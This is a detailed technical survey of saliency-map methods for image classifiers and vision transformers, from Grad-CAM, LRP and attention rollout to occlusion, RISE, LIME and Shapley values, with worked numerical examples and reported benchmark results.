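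In a cat-versus-dog classifier, if brightening a pixel raises both scores equally, the pixel may look important in a map of the raw cat score but has zero importance in a map of the cat probability. The probability map therefore comes closer to explaining why the model predicts cat rather than dog.

The formula also shows that the gradients of probabilities nearly vanish for the pictures about which the classifier is most confident. When both probabilities are 0.5, p(cat) × p(dog) is 0.25, but when p(cat) is 0.999, the product is only about 0.001. Integrated gradients suffers less from this because the path from the baseline usually passes through pictures for which neither probability is close to 1.

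Raw scores also have a weakness. Two networks can give identical probabilities but have very different raw-score maps, because adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, except for methods whose gradients tend to vanish. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that integrated gradients and similar methods did better with raw scores. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), which is mainly about Grad-CAM, says that the choice is still debated and that most methods use raw scores. Anyone presenting a saliency map should at least note whether it explains the raw score or the probability.

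### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline for photographs, because it contains no objects and its class scores are close to zero. But the formula multiplies by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, which is zero for black pixels. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a network correctly recognized a killer whale, but the map left out the whale's black parts. A baseline of any other single colour causes the same problem for objects of that colour.

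The article examines several alternatives, each with a weakness of its own.

| Baseline | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The colour farthest from each pixel's own | The baseline still contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| A blurred copy of the photograph | Fine detail gets more importance than smooth areas |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the baseline by chance and get almost no importance |
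| Many training photographs, with the results averaged | The calculation needs more samples to settle |

The choice of baseline can make a large difference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 photographs, using a benchmark on which higher scores are better. The method scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

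*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that the usual black, blurred and noisy baselines can suppress the importance of diseased regions in medical images, because those regions may differ least from the baseline when they should differ most. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), applied to microscope slides of tissue, uses samples from the opposite class as the baseline, so it compares a slide with a tumour to slides without one. For a cat photograph, the equivalent baseline would be made from pictures of dogs.

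That baseline would change the question from "Why cat, compared with nothing?" to "Why cat, compared with dog?". *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this as a possible advantage, because an explicit baseline makes clear which question the explanation addresses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, conclude that no method is free of such assumptions and that researchers should report them along with the map. This seems right, since nobody can tell from the heatmap alone whether a dark patch is unimportant or just the same colour as the baseline.

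### What people see

To most viewers, maps made with plain gradients or integrated gradients look like scattered bright specks, and SmoothGrad maps look similar but softer. Guided backpropagation maps look like pencil sketches. They are the only ones of the four that are easy to read, partly because they trace the edges in the photograph.

The methods score single pixels, while people think in terms of parts such as ears and tails, so a viewer has to group the dots into parts and guess whether the stray ones matter. Ancona and colleagues also found that, on a large photograph classifier, all the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the label, which produced much of the speckle. Even a tidy map can be hard to interpret. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease, the edges of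 the lesions counted in favour of the grade and their interiors counted against it. They took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion, which isn't obvious to someone who expects the whole lesion to light up.

A readable map can still be wrong. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained on pictures of handwritten digits, each with a patch in the top left corner whose brightness indicated the correct answer. A simple edge detector, which uses nothing from the network, highlighted the digit, which looked sensible. A version of integrated gradients that averages over training pictures highlighted the corner. Removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

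Researchers still use and develop gradient methods despite these difficulties. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, describe plain and integrated gradients as especially popular but say the maps are often noisy and unstable. They attribute part of the problem to the classifier and get sparser maps by changing how they train it. Others modify the path from the baseline. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) brings in the least important pixels first to reduce noise outside the object, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* is a more recent example. SmoothGrad remains a familiar add-on for reducing noise. Gradient times input is now less prominent as a method in its own right, although several later methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline.

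Guided backpropagation is also still in use. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) included it, with about 6,000 citations, as one of three popular methods. In an experiment with 166 people, guided backpropagation did best on mathematical measures of quality, but Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions instead of single pixels, was the most helpful to people trying to judge the classifier.

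## Computing importance from feature maps and transformer layers

Grad-CAM measures importance in a late layer of the network, where each number corresponds to a whole region of the picture, so its highlights are easier to read but much coarser. Many newer classifiers are transformers, which process pictures differently and need their own methods.

### Feature maps and class activation mapping

A convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the 2010s, slides small grids of weights called filters across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map, or channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer slides its own filters over these feature maps. Early filters typically respond to edges and colours, and late ones to larger patterns such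 as an ear. The feature maps shrink along the way, and the final layers often have hundreds of them, each 7 by 7 cells.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end in a particularly simple way. These networks add up each final feature map and compute every class score as a weighted sum of the totals:

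cat score = Σₖ wₖ × (sum of Aₖ over all cells)

Aₖ is feature map k, and wₖ is its weight for "cat". The order of addition doesn't matter, so a program can compute the weighted sum in each cell first:

CAM value of a cell = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(cell)

The values of all the cells add up to the cat score, so the map divides the score exactly by location.

To test the maps, Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted area and checked whether it matched the object. With five guesses per photograph, the error was 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps. The researchers also modified and retrained a network so that its last grid had 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. This reduced the error on another set of photographs from 49.3% to 43.0%, but made the network's labels slightly less accurate. Most networks didn't end in the way CAM required, so using it meant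 rebuilding and retraining them.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by replacing the output weights with gradients. The program computes the gradient of the class score at every cell of the last feature maps and averages the gradients within each channel. It then uses these averages as weights, adds up the weighted channels, and sets negative results to zero:

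weight of channel k = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all cells

Grad-CAM map = max(0, Σₖ weightₖ × Aₖ)

Suppose a photograph shows a cat above a dog, and the last layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. Channel 1 responds to pointed ears and has the values [[4, 1], [0, 0]], written row by row. Channel 2 responds to floppy ears and has the values [[0, 0], [2, 4]]. If the gradients of the cat score in channel 1 are [[0.8, 0.6], [0.4, 0.2]], the channel's weight is their average, 0.5. Floppy ears lower the cat score, so let channel 2's weight be −0.25.

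| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

The map is [[2, 0.5], [0, 0]]. The program enlarges the map to the size of the photograph and lays it on top. The highlight covers the cat's ears.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes, and they found that keeping the negative values made the maps worse at locating objects. But dropping them also hides that the dog lowered the cat score, so someone who sees only the highlight can't tell whether the bottom half was irrelevant or counted against the label.

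Grad-CAM locates objects about as well as CAM without retraining the network. On VGG-16, its localization error with a single guess was 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for plain gradient maps. The version of VGG-16 that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt for CAM mislabelled 33.4% of the photographs, compared with 30.4% for the original.

Averaging the gradients discards information about where in the grid they were large. A variant called LayerCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient if that gradient is positive, so the top left cell of the example becomes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Grad-CAM++ changes the weights so that the map is more likely to highlight several cats in one picture. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the photograph with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score as that channel's weight, which is slow when there are hundreds of channels.

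### Why the highlight is a blob

A typical input image is 224 by 224 pixels. If the last grid is 7 by 7, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the map contains only 49 numbers. The software interpolates the pixels between them, which turns the blocks into a smooth blob. The blob's soft outline therefore contains no information about the cat's outline, and an ear 20 pixels wide gets the same value as the wall beside it.

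A cell's value can also depend on pixels outside the cell, because each layer combines numbers from neighbouring positions. In Molnar's greyhound photograph, for example, the values of the cells over the book may depend partly on the dog around it.

Earlier layers give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from these layers distinguished classes less well. They instead multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to produce Guided Grad-CAM. In a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the combined map for the cat showed its stripes, ears and eyes but not the dog. Grad-CAM supplies the location in such a map, and guided backpropagation supplies the detail. Because guided backpropagation partly traces edges in the photograph, the crisp stripes are weaker evidence than they seem to be that the network used them.

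### Passing the score backwards

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the pixels. LRP starts with the score and works back one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed.

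Suppose a cat score of 6 consists of 4 points from an ear unit and 2 from a whisker unit. Their relevances are 4 and 2. If the ear unit's 4 points came from two edge units that contributed 3 and 1, those units get relevances of 3 and 1. The total is still 6. This is the conservation rule, which requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the class score. The basic formula is:

relevance of unit i = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] × relevance of unit j

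Here xᵢwᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit j, and ε is a small number with the same sign as zⱼ. Without ε, the relevances can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 2 and received contributions of 5 and −4, it passes back 10 and −8. These add up to 2, but both are much larger than 2 in magnitude. Setting ε to 1 halves them to 5 and −4, which add up to 1, so half the relevance is lost.

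LRP maps usually show evidence both for and against a class. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied LRP to tissue images and coloured pixels red if they supported the class and blue if they contradicted it.

Conservation, like completeness in integrated gradients, fixes the total but not how it is divided. When ε is zero and there are only ReLUs between the layers, the basic formula gives the same speckled map as gradient times input. Practitioners therefore use other rules for some layers, such as one that favours positive contributions, and the map depends on which rules they choose.

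### Patches and attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. At that patch size, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patch tokens. The network adds one more, the class token, and computes the class scores from its final value.

In each layer, every token collects information from the others through a step called attention:

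new value of token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × vⱼ

The list vⱼ contains the information available from token j. The attention weight aᵢⱼ determines how much of it is added to token i, and the weights for each token i add up to 1. A layer has several sets of these weights, called heads. The layer then adds the result to the token's old value through a skip connection.

The network has already computed its attention weights, so the class token's weights in the last layer can be arranged in a 14 by 14 grid and used as a saliency map. This map can rank patches wrongly because it leaves out the values that the weights multiply. Suppose the class token gives a sofa patch a weight of 0.6 and an ear patch 0.4. If the sofa's information adds 0.5 points to the cat score per unit of attention and the ear's adds 5, the sofa contributes 0.3 points and the ear 2, but the map still highlights the sofa more strongly. *Class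 Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, likewise notes that a token can receive high attention without being important for the label. Attention maps also don't depend on the class, so the map is the same for cat and dog.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, dealt with another problem, which is that by the last layer each token already contains information from other patches. Their method, attention rollout, traces the weights back through all the layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives a common version:

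Â = 0.5 × (attention averaged over heads) + 0.5 × I

rollout = product of Â over all layers

I is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping its old value. Suppose that in the last of two layers the class token attends only to the ear token, so half its value comes from itself and half from the ear. If the ear token's attention in the first layer was 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the sofa, mixing in its old value makes this 0.6 and 0.4. Through the ear token, rollout then gives the ear 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the sofa 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, whereas the last layer's attention alone would give the sofa 0.

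Rollout still leaves out the value vectors, the layers between the attention steps, and the class. It therefore doesn't show how information from the image affected the cat score, which is what a viewer asking "Why cat?" wants to know. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* argues that rollout reflects how a transformer routes information more closely than gradient methods do, which may be true.

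### Weighting attention by its effect on the class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made rollout depend on the class. They multiply the LRP relevance of each attention weight by the gradient of the class score at that weight, average the positive products over the heads, and then combine the layers as rollout does:

Ā = I + average over heads of max(0, gradient × relevance)

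map = product of Ā over all layers

The method was tested on a standard vision transformer. One test deleted pixels from most to least important and measured the model's remaining accuracy, where lower is better. Another measured how well the pixels marked as important overlapped with outlines of the objects in 4,276 photographs, where higher is better.

| Method | Accuracy during deletion (%) | Overlap with the object (%) |
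|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 32.89 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 61.95 |

The new method scored best on both tests, beating rollout by 3 points on deletion, which measures faithfulness, and by 6.5 points on overlap, which measures whether the map looks sensible. The clearer gain was that it produced different maps for two different objects in the same photograph. Among the other methods, only Grad-CAM did this, and its maps were poor.

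Chefer and colleagues later dropped LRP and multiplied attention by its gradient. This simpler version is now a common basis for explaining models that combine images and text. Like Grad-CAM, it can't show evidence against a class.

### Relevance propagation for transformers

LRP did badly in that comparison partly because its usual rules don't suit transformers. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out new ones. For the softmax that produces the attention weights, their rule is:

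relevance of input i = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the input, sᵢ is the attention weight that softmax computes from it, and Rᵢ is the relevance of that weight. The subtraction is there because the weights have a fixed sum, so raising one lowers the others. Even when every input is zero, softmax outputs equal weights, which can't be attributed to any input. Achtibat and colleagues therefore leave some relevance unassigned instead of enforcing conservation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) identifies this softmax rule as a major source of error and finds that AttnLRP's result depends on how the same calculation is implemented.

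*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) explains why ordinary gradients also fail. Transformers repeatedly divide a token's numbers by their standard deviation. Making all the numbers 1% larger therefore doesn't change the result, so gradient times input adds up to almost zero, however much the token matters. Multiplication instead makes the total too large. For 3 × 4 = 12, gradient times input credits each factor with 12, for a total of 24.

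Their remedy changes only the backward calculation, so the model's predictions stay the same. It treats the divisor and the attention weights as constants, and halves the gradients where two branches of the network multiply each other. The table shows deletion scores for one vision transformer on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a collection of cat and dog photographs, and the average over four collections, with 1,000 pictures from each. Higher is better here. FullGrad+ adds up gradient times input at every layer, including the layers' constants.

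| Method | Cats and dogs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | 13.7 | 26.9 |
| Rollout | 21.2 | 35.1 |
| AttnLRP | 30.3 | 40.6 |
| Raw attention | 37.2 | 43.1 |
| Attention × gradient | 44.1 | 53.4 |
| FullGrad+ | 35.3 | 48.1 |
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | 57.3 | 62.8 |

These results conflict with earlier ones. Raw attention did better than rollout here but worse in Chefer and colleagues' deletion test, and AttnLRP did worse than raw attention, although Achtibat and colleagues had reported that it outperformed other methods "by a large margin". The ranking evidently depends on the model, how patches are deleted and each method's settings. LibraGrad did best in this comparison, but because it holds the attention weights constant, it assigns no importance to a patch that mattered only by directing attention to another patch.

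Newer papers fix specific problems with these methods. Transformers encode each patch's position as numbers added to the patch, and *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods broke the conservation rule by ignoring these numbers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the list of basic operations that the software records for any network, so LRP doesn't have to be rewritten for each network design. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to give more important attention heads more weight in rollout.

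### Maps for models that match images to text

CLIP and similar models let the user supply the labels as text instead of using a fixed list. One part of the model turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for each text, such as "cat". The class score is the similarity between the two lists, and the picture gets the label with the highest score. Grad-CAM and the attention methods work as before with this score.

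Because the user can type anything, it is easy to ask for a map of something that isn't there. Ask for "cat" on a photograph of a dog, and the map often highlights the dog. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, trace this to the similarity between texts. The list of numbers for "cat" is partly a copy of the list for "dog":

cat text = s × dog text + remainder

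The number s is the similarity of the two texts. If the map depends linearly on the text, which is only approximately true of many methods, then:

cat map = s × dog map + map of the remainder

With s = 0.6, the cat map contains a copy of the dog map at 60% strength. Across all pairs of 1,000 common labels, the average similarity was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10, so every pair has some copying.

Their fix, orthogonal semantic projection, removes what the text shares with a list of related concepts before computing the map. For the main results, a language model supplied 40 concepts per label, including look-alikes and things often found in the same scene. The researchers tested five map methods on three models and scored how well the maps separated present from absent objects, with 50 as chance level. The average score rose from 70.7 to 75.5, and Grad-CAM on CLIP rose from 65.4 to 71.8.

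The visual examples suggest that the false highlights vanish, but the averages show less improvement. Overlap with the outline should have fallen for absent objects, but it barely changed, from 40.1% to 40.3%. It rose from 48.2% to 51.6% for objects in the picture, so most of the gain came from better maps of things that were present.

If CLIP gives a dog photograph a fairly high cat score because dogs and cats both have fur and four legs, then a cat map that highlights the dog is faithful, and arguably not an error. Removing what the two classes share shows only what in the picture is specific to cats. The user may well want to know that, but the resulting map no longer explains the score that CLIP computed.

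### Maps for models that write answers

Generative vision-language models write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so there is no single class score to explain. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) makes a map for each token by multiplying attention by its positive gradient. It gives more weight to influential attention heads and deeper layers, then averages the maps, favouring tokens that the model was confident about and that relate closely to the question.

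Shen compared GLIMPSE's maps for a model with 32 billion parameters with records of where people looked for the answer. The rank correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for the best earlier method. In a deletion test that removed up to 30% of the picture, the model's average confidence was 0.617 with GLIMPSE's ranking and 0.719 with the best alternative, where lower is better. The human maps, which use no information from the model, scored 0.589, so GLIMPSE missed some regions that the model needed. GLIMPSE's agreement with people also disappeared without the extra weight it gives to deep layers, which is a design choice.

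In one example, a model was asked what type of tennis court a picture showed, and it correctly answered clay. People had looked at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines.

Researchers have also begun to use these calculations to change a model's answers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules while a model is answering, to reduce false statements about the image.

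### Asking the model about strips of the picture

*AnswerMap* (2026) describes a method that uses nothing from inside the model except the probabilities of its answers. It cuts the picture into, say, eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the object is in it. The importance of a cell is the product of two probabilities:

importance of cell (i, j) = P(yes for row i) × P(yes for column j)

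If the model gives a row a 0.9 probability of containing the cat and a column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 questions, whereas covering one cell at a time takes 65 runs. The method also works on commercial models whose internals are secret, if the company's interface returns the answer probabilities.

The researchers asked a small open model to point at objects and checked whether the maps were high there. AnswerMap ranked the cell the model chose above a random one with probability 0.82, compared with 0.65 for covering up cells and 0.38 for attention, which was worse than guessing. They then greyed out each method's eight highest cells and repeated questions that the model had answered correctly. This changed 53.4% of its answers about text in photographs for AnswerMap, 48.8% for covering up cells, 36.8% for attention × gradient and 18.8% for attention,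 compared with 8.2% for random cells. On three other models, AnswerMap's lead over covering up cells in this test was less than one percentage point, so its main advantage there is that it needs less computation.

The maps also help detect when the model reports an object that isn't in the picture. On a benchmark that asks whether a named object is present, the model said yes 4,006 times, and 223 of those answers were wrong. When a correct yes was compared with a wrong one, the map for the correct answer had the higher peak 83% of the time.

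The method can highlight empty areas when an image contains two separate objects. If one cat is at the top left and another at the bottom right, the model classifies both rows and both columns as positive, so the map also highlights the two empty corners. The strips also test whether a region is enough by itself for a positive prediction, not whether the model used it when classifying the whole image. If the model classifies a strip that shows only a sofa as positive, the map exposes a shortcut. But if the sofa only makes the prediction positive when a blurry animal is lying on it, the model may classify the sofa strip as negative, and the map will miss the shortcut.

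## Computing importance by altering the image

Like AnswerMap, most methods that alter the image need only the model's outputs, so the same program works on a convolutional network or a transformer. They usually hide part of the image and record how the class score changes.

To compare these methods, suppose a program divides a photograph of a cat into three regions, the face (F), the body (B) and the grass (G), and runs the classifier on every combination of visible regions, with the rest greyed out.

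| Visible regions | Cat score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| F | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 |
| G | 0.10 |
| F and B | 0.85 |
| F and G | 0.90 |
| B and G | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.95 |

The face and the body are largely redundant. Either one gives a fairly high score alone, but adding the body to the face raises the score by only 0.05.

### Covering one patch at a time

The simplest method, occlusion, hides one region and measures how much the score drops. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's label changed to "tennis ball".

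The places where covering the image lowered the label's score most didn't always match the places where a late feature map responded most strongly. In a picture of a car, the feature map responded to the writing on the car, but the label depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network is therefore weak evidence that the score depends on that spot, and covering the spot tests this directly.

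In the cat example, hiding the face lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.60, a drop of 0.35. Hiding the grass lowers it by 0.10, and hiding the body lowers it by only 0.05. The body ranks below the grass even though the body alone scores 0.50 and the grass alone scores 0.10. This is because the face keeps the score high when the body is hidden. A small drop shows that the classifier can do without a region, but it may still have used that region when it was visible.

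The size of the square matters for the same reason. A small square may leave enough of the cat's face to recognize, while a large one hides the face along with whatever is next to it.

### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many places at once. Their program covers the photograph with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average score of the pictures in which it was visible:

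importance of pixel i = [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σₖ S(x × Mₖ) × Mₖ(i)

Here x × Mₖ is the photograph with mask k applied, and Mₖ(i) is 1 if the mask leaves pixel i visible and 0 if the pixel is hidden. N is the number of masks, and E[M] is the average visibility of a pixel.

To make a mask, the program switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the picture, and shifts it by a random distance. Switching single pixels on and off instead could make the score jump erratically, and there would be far too many possible masks to sample well.

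If every combination is equally likely, the face gets the average of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, which is 0.875. The body gets 0.725 and the grass about 0.64. The body now outranks the grass because many masks hide the face. The grass gets a large value even though it never adds more than 0.10, because the face or the body is usually visible at the same time. Only the differences between values in a RISE map are meaningful, and the values don't add up to the score.

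RISE can make a puzzling label understandable. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

RISE also did well in the deletion tests of *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, where lower scores are better. It scored about 0.1 on all four networks, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 for methods matched to each network's design. The tests replaced pixels with zeros, as RISE does, which may have favoured it. RISE's maps can also be noisy, especially when a picture contains objects of different sizes.

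### Searching for one mask

A program can also look for the single most informative mask, as Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, proposed. One version looks for the smallest area whose removal destroys the score:

minimize λ × (hidden area) + S(photograph without that area)

The number λ sets the price of hiding more. Another version looks for the smallest area that keeps the score high:

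minimize λ × (visible area) − S(photograph with only that area)

Suppose the three regions of the cat photograph are equally large and each carries a penalty of 0.2. The deletion version hides the face and the body, which leaves a score of 0.10 and a total of 0.4 + 0.10 = 0.50. Hiding the face alone would leave a score of 0.60 and a total of 0.2 + 0.60 = 0.80. The preservation version keeps only the face, which gives a score of 0.80 and a total of 0.2 − 0.80 = −0.60. Both answers are correct, but someone who saw only the preserved face might conclude that the body had no effect on the classifier's score.

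Fong and Vedaldi's program improves the mask over about 300 steps by following the gradient of the score, so it needs access to the network's internals. It can find masks that exploit the network's quirks. For a photograph of a cup, the program produced a mask that added swirls along the rim instead of removing the cup. Fong and Vedaldi discouraged such masks by using a coarse mask, penalizing abrupt changes in it, and shifting the picture slightly at each step.

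The improved masks were small and easy to check. Another method had highlighted a truck's rear bumper, but covering the bumper raised the classifier's truck score from 0.717 to 0.850. In an image of a plate of chocolate sauce, the mask highlighted the spoon, so the classifier seems to be using the spoon as a shortcut to recognize the sauce.

No rule determines the right value of λ. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids the choice by fixing the mask's area, finding the best mask with that area, and then searching for the smallest area at which the best mask reaches a chosen score.

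### Fitting a simple formula

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", imitates the classifier around one photograph with a formula simple enough to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it and used it, among other things, to explain a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. For an image, it works in four steps:

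1. A segmentation program divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
2. LIME greys out a random selection of superpixels, runs the classifier, and repeats this many times.
3. It gives each altered picture a weight, which is larger the more the picture resembles the original.
4. It fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible. Each superpixel's coefficient is its importance.

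The formula g is the one that minimizes

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered picture, f(z) is its class score, and z′ is a list with a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each hidden one. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D measures how far the altered picture is from the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω(g) limits how many superpixels the formula may use.

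Suppose LIME uses all eight versions of the cat photograph and halves the weight for each hidden region. The best formula is then:

cat score ≈ 0.20 + 0.50 × F + 0.20 × B + 0.10 × G

The linear formula predicts 1.00 for the complete photograph instead of 0.95, because it can't express the redundancy between face and body. The ranking also depends on the weights, which viewers never see. If each hidden region cut the weight to less than an eighth, the body would rank below the grass, and as the weights fell more steeply, the coefficients would approach the occlusion drops.

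LIME's formula can fit the classifier's scores poorly. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a classifier of scanned documents. The average R², the share of the variation in the score that the formula captures, ranged from 0.22 to 0.57, depending on how they divided the page. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating the fit and reporting it to the user, which seems the least anyone who shows a LIME map should do.

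Highlighting superpixels can't explain every classification. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no set of superpixels can show that the colour of the whole picture was the reason.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. They proposed SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Computing these values for an image means revealing its regions one at a time, crediting each with the rise in the score when it appears, and averaging each region's credit over all possible orders.

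If the face appears before the body, the face adds 0.80 and the body adds 0.05. If the body appears before the face, the body adds 0.50 and the face adds 0.35. Each case occurs in half of the six possible orders, so the face averages 0.575 and the body 0.275. The grass adds 0.10 in every order. The three values sum to 0.95, the score of the complete photograph.

The general formula for n regions is:

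φᵢ = Σ over S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S runs over every set of regions that leaves out region i, |S| is the number of regions in the set, and v(S) is the class score when only those regions are visible. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

| Method | Face | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
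| RISE | 0.875 | 0.725 | 0.64 |
| LIME, weight halved per hidden region | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shapley values | 0.575 | 0.275 | 0.10 |

Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values have three properties together. The values account for the whole score, a region missing from the original image gets a value of zero, and a region's value never falls when the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before in every combination of regions. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three properties.

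These properties make Shapley values a defensible default, but an average can hide how much a region's contribution depends on which other regions are visible. The body's 0.275 is the average of the 0.50 it adds without the face and the 0.05 it adds with it. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that a region with a high average may be redundant once another is visible, and that a region may become decisive only in a particular combination. The paper therefore searches for a good order in which to reveal the regions.

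Computing exact values requires a score for every combination of regions, which takes 8 runs for three regions but about 10¹⁵ for 50. Programs estimate the values instead, usually in one of two ways.

Permutation sampling draws some of the possible orders at random. According to *Selective Explanations* (2024), m orders of d regions take md + 1 runs, so 20 orders of 50 regions take 1,001. KernelSHAP instead fits a linear formula as LIME does, but gives a combination with s of the n regions visible this weight:

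weight = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of n. The weight is largest when nearly everything is visible or nearly everything is hidden, whereas LIME gives high weight only to pictures close to the original. Sarpong and Commey note that permutation sampling is correct on average, while KernelSHAP can give more accurate estimates from the same number of runs.

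Both improve when the program pairs its samples. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that averaging the results from a single order and its reverse gives the exact values if regions interact only in pairs. The cat example meets this condition, but a real network may not. In the example, the order face, body, grass gives those regions 0.80, 0.05 and 0.10, and the reverse order gives them 0.35, 0.50 and 0.10. The averages are the Shapley values.

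### Filling the gap

A program can't just delete part of a photograph, because a convolutional network needs a number for every pixel. In theory, SHAP averages the score over all the pictures that share the visible regions. Nobody can collect every photograph that contains this cat's face, so programs fill the gap with something such as grey, black, noise or a blur. Integrated gradients has the same problem with its choice of baseline, but a half-covered photograph also has hard edges and blocks that were absent from the network's training images.

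In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of a flatworm photograph, and ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle", depending on the patches. Once they had covered a quarter of a picture, the network's labels usually had little to do with what was still visible. The score can therefore drop because of the black squares rather than because of what they hide.

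They then ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours. The regions it ranked highest with different colours agreed little more than randomly chosen regions would. The fill colour, which is supposed to represent the absence of content, largely determined the explanation.

More elaborate fills don't always help. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight flat fills to explain why a network had labelled a photograph "band-aid". The fills included black, the superpixel's own average colour and the average colour of its neighbours, but none made the band-aid the most important superpixel. A fill of a similar colour barely changes the picture, and the shape of the patch can reveal what it covers.

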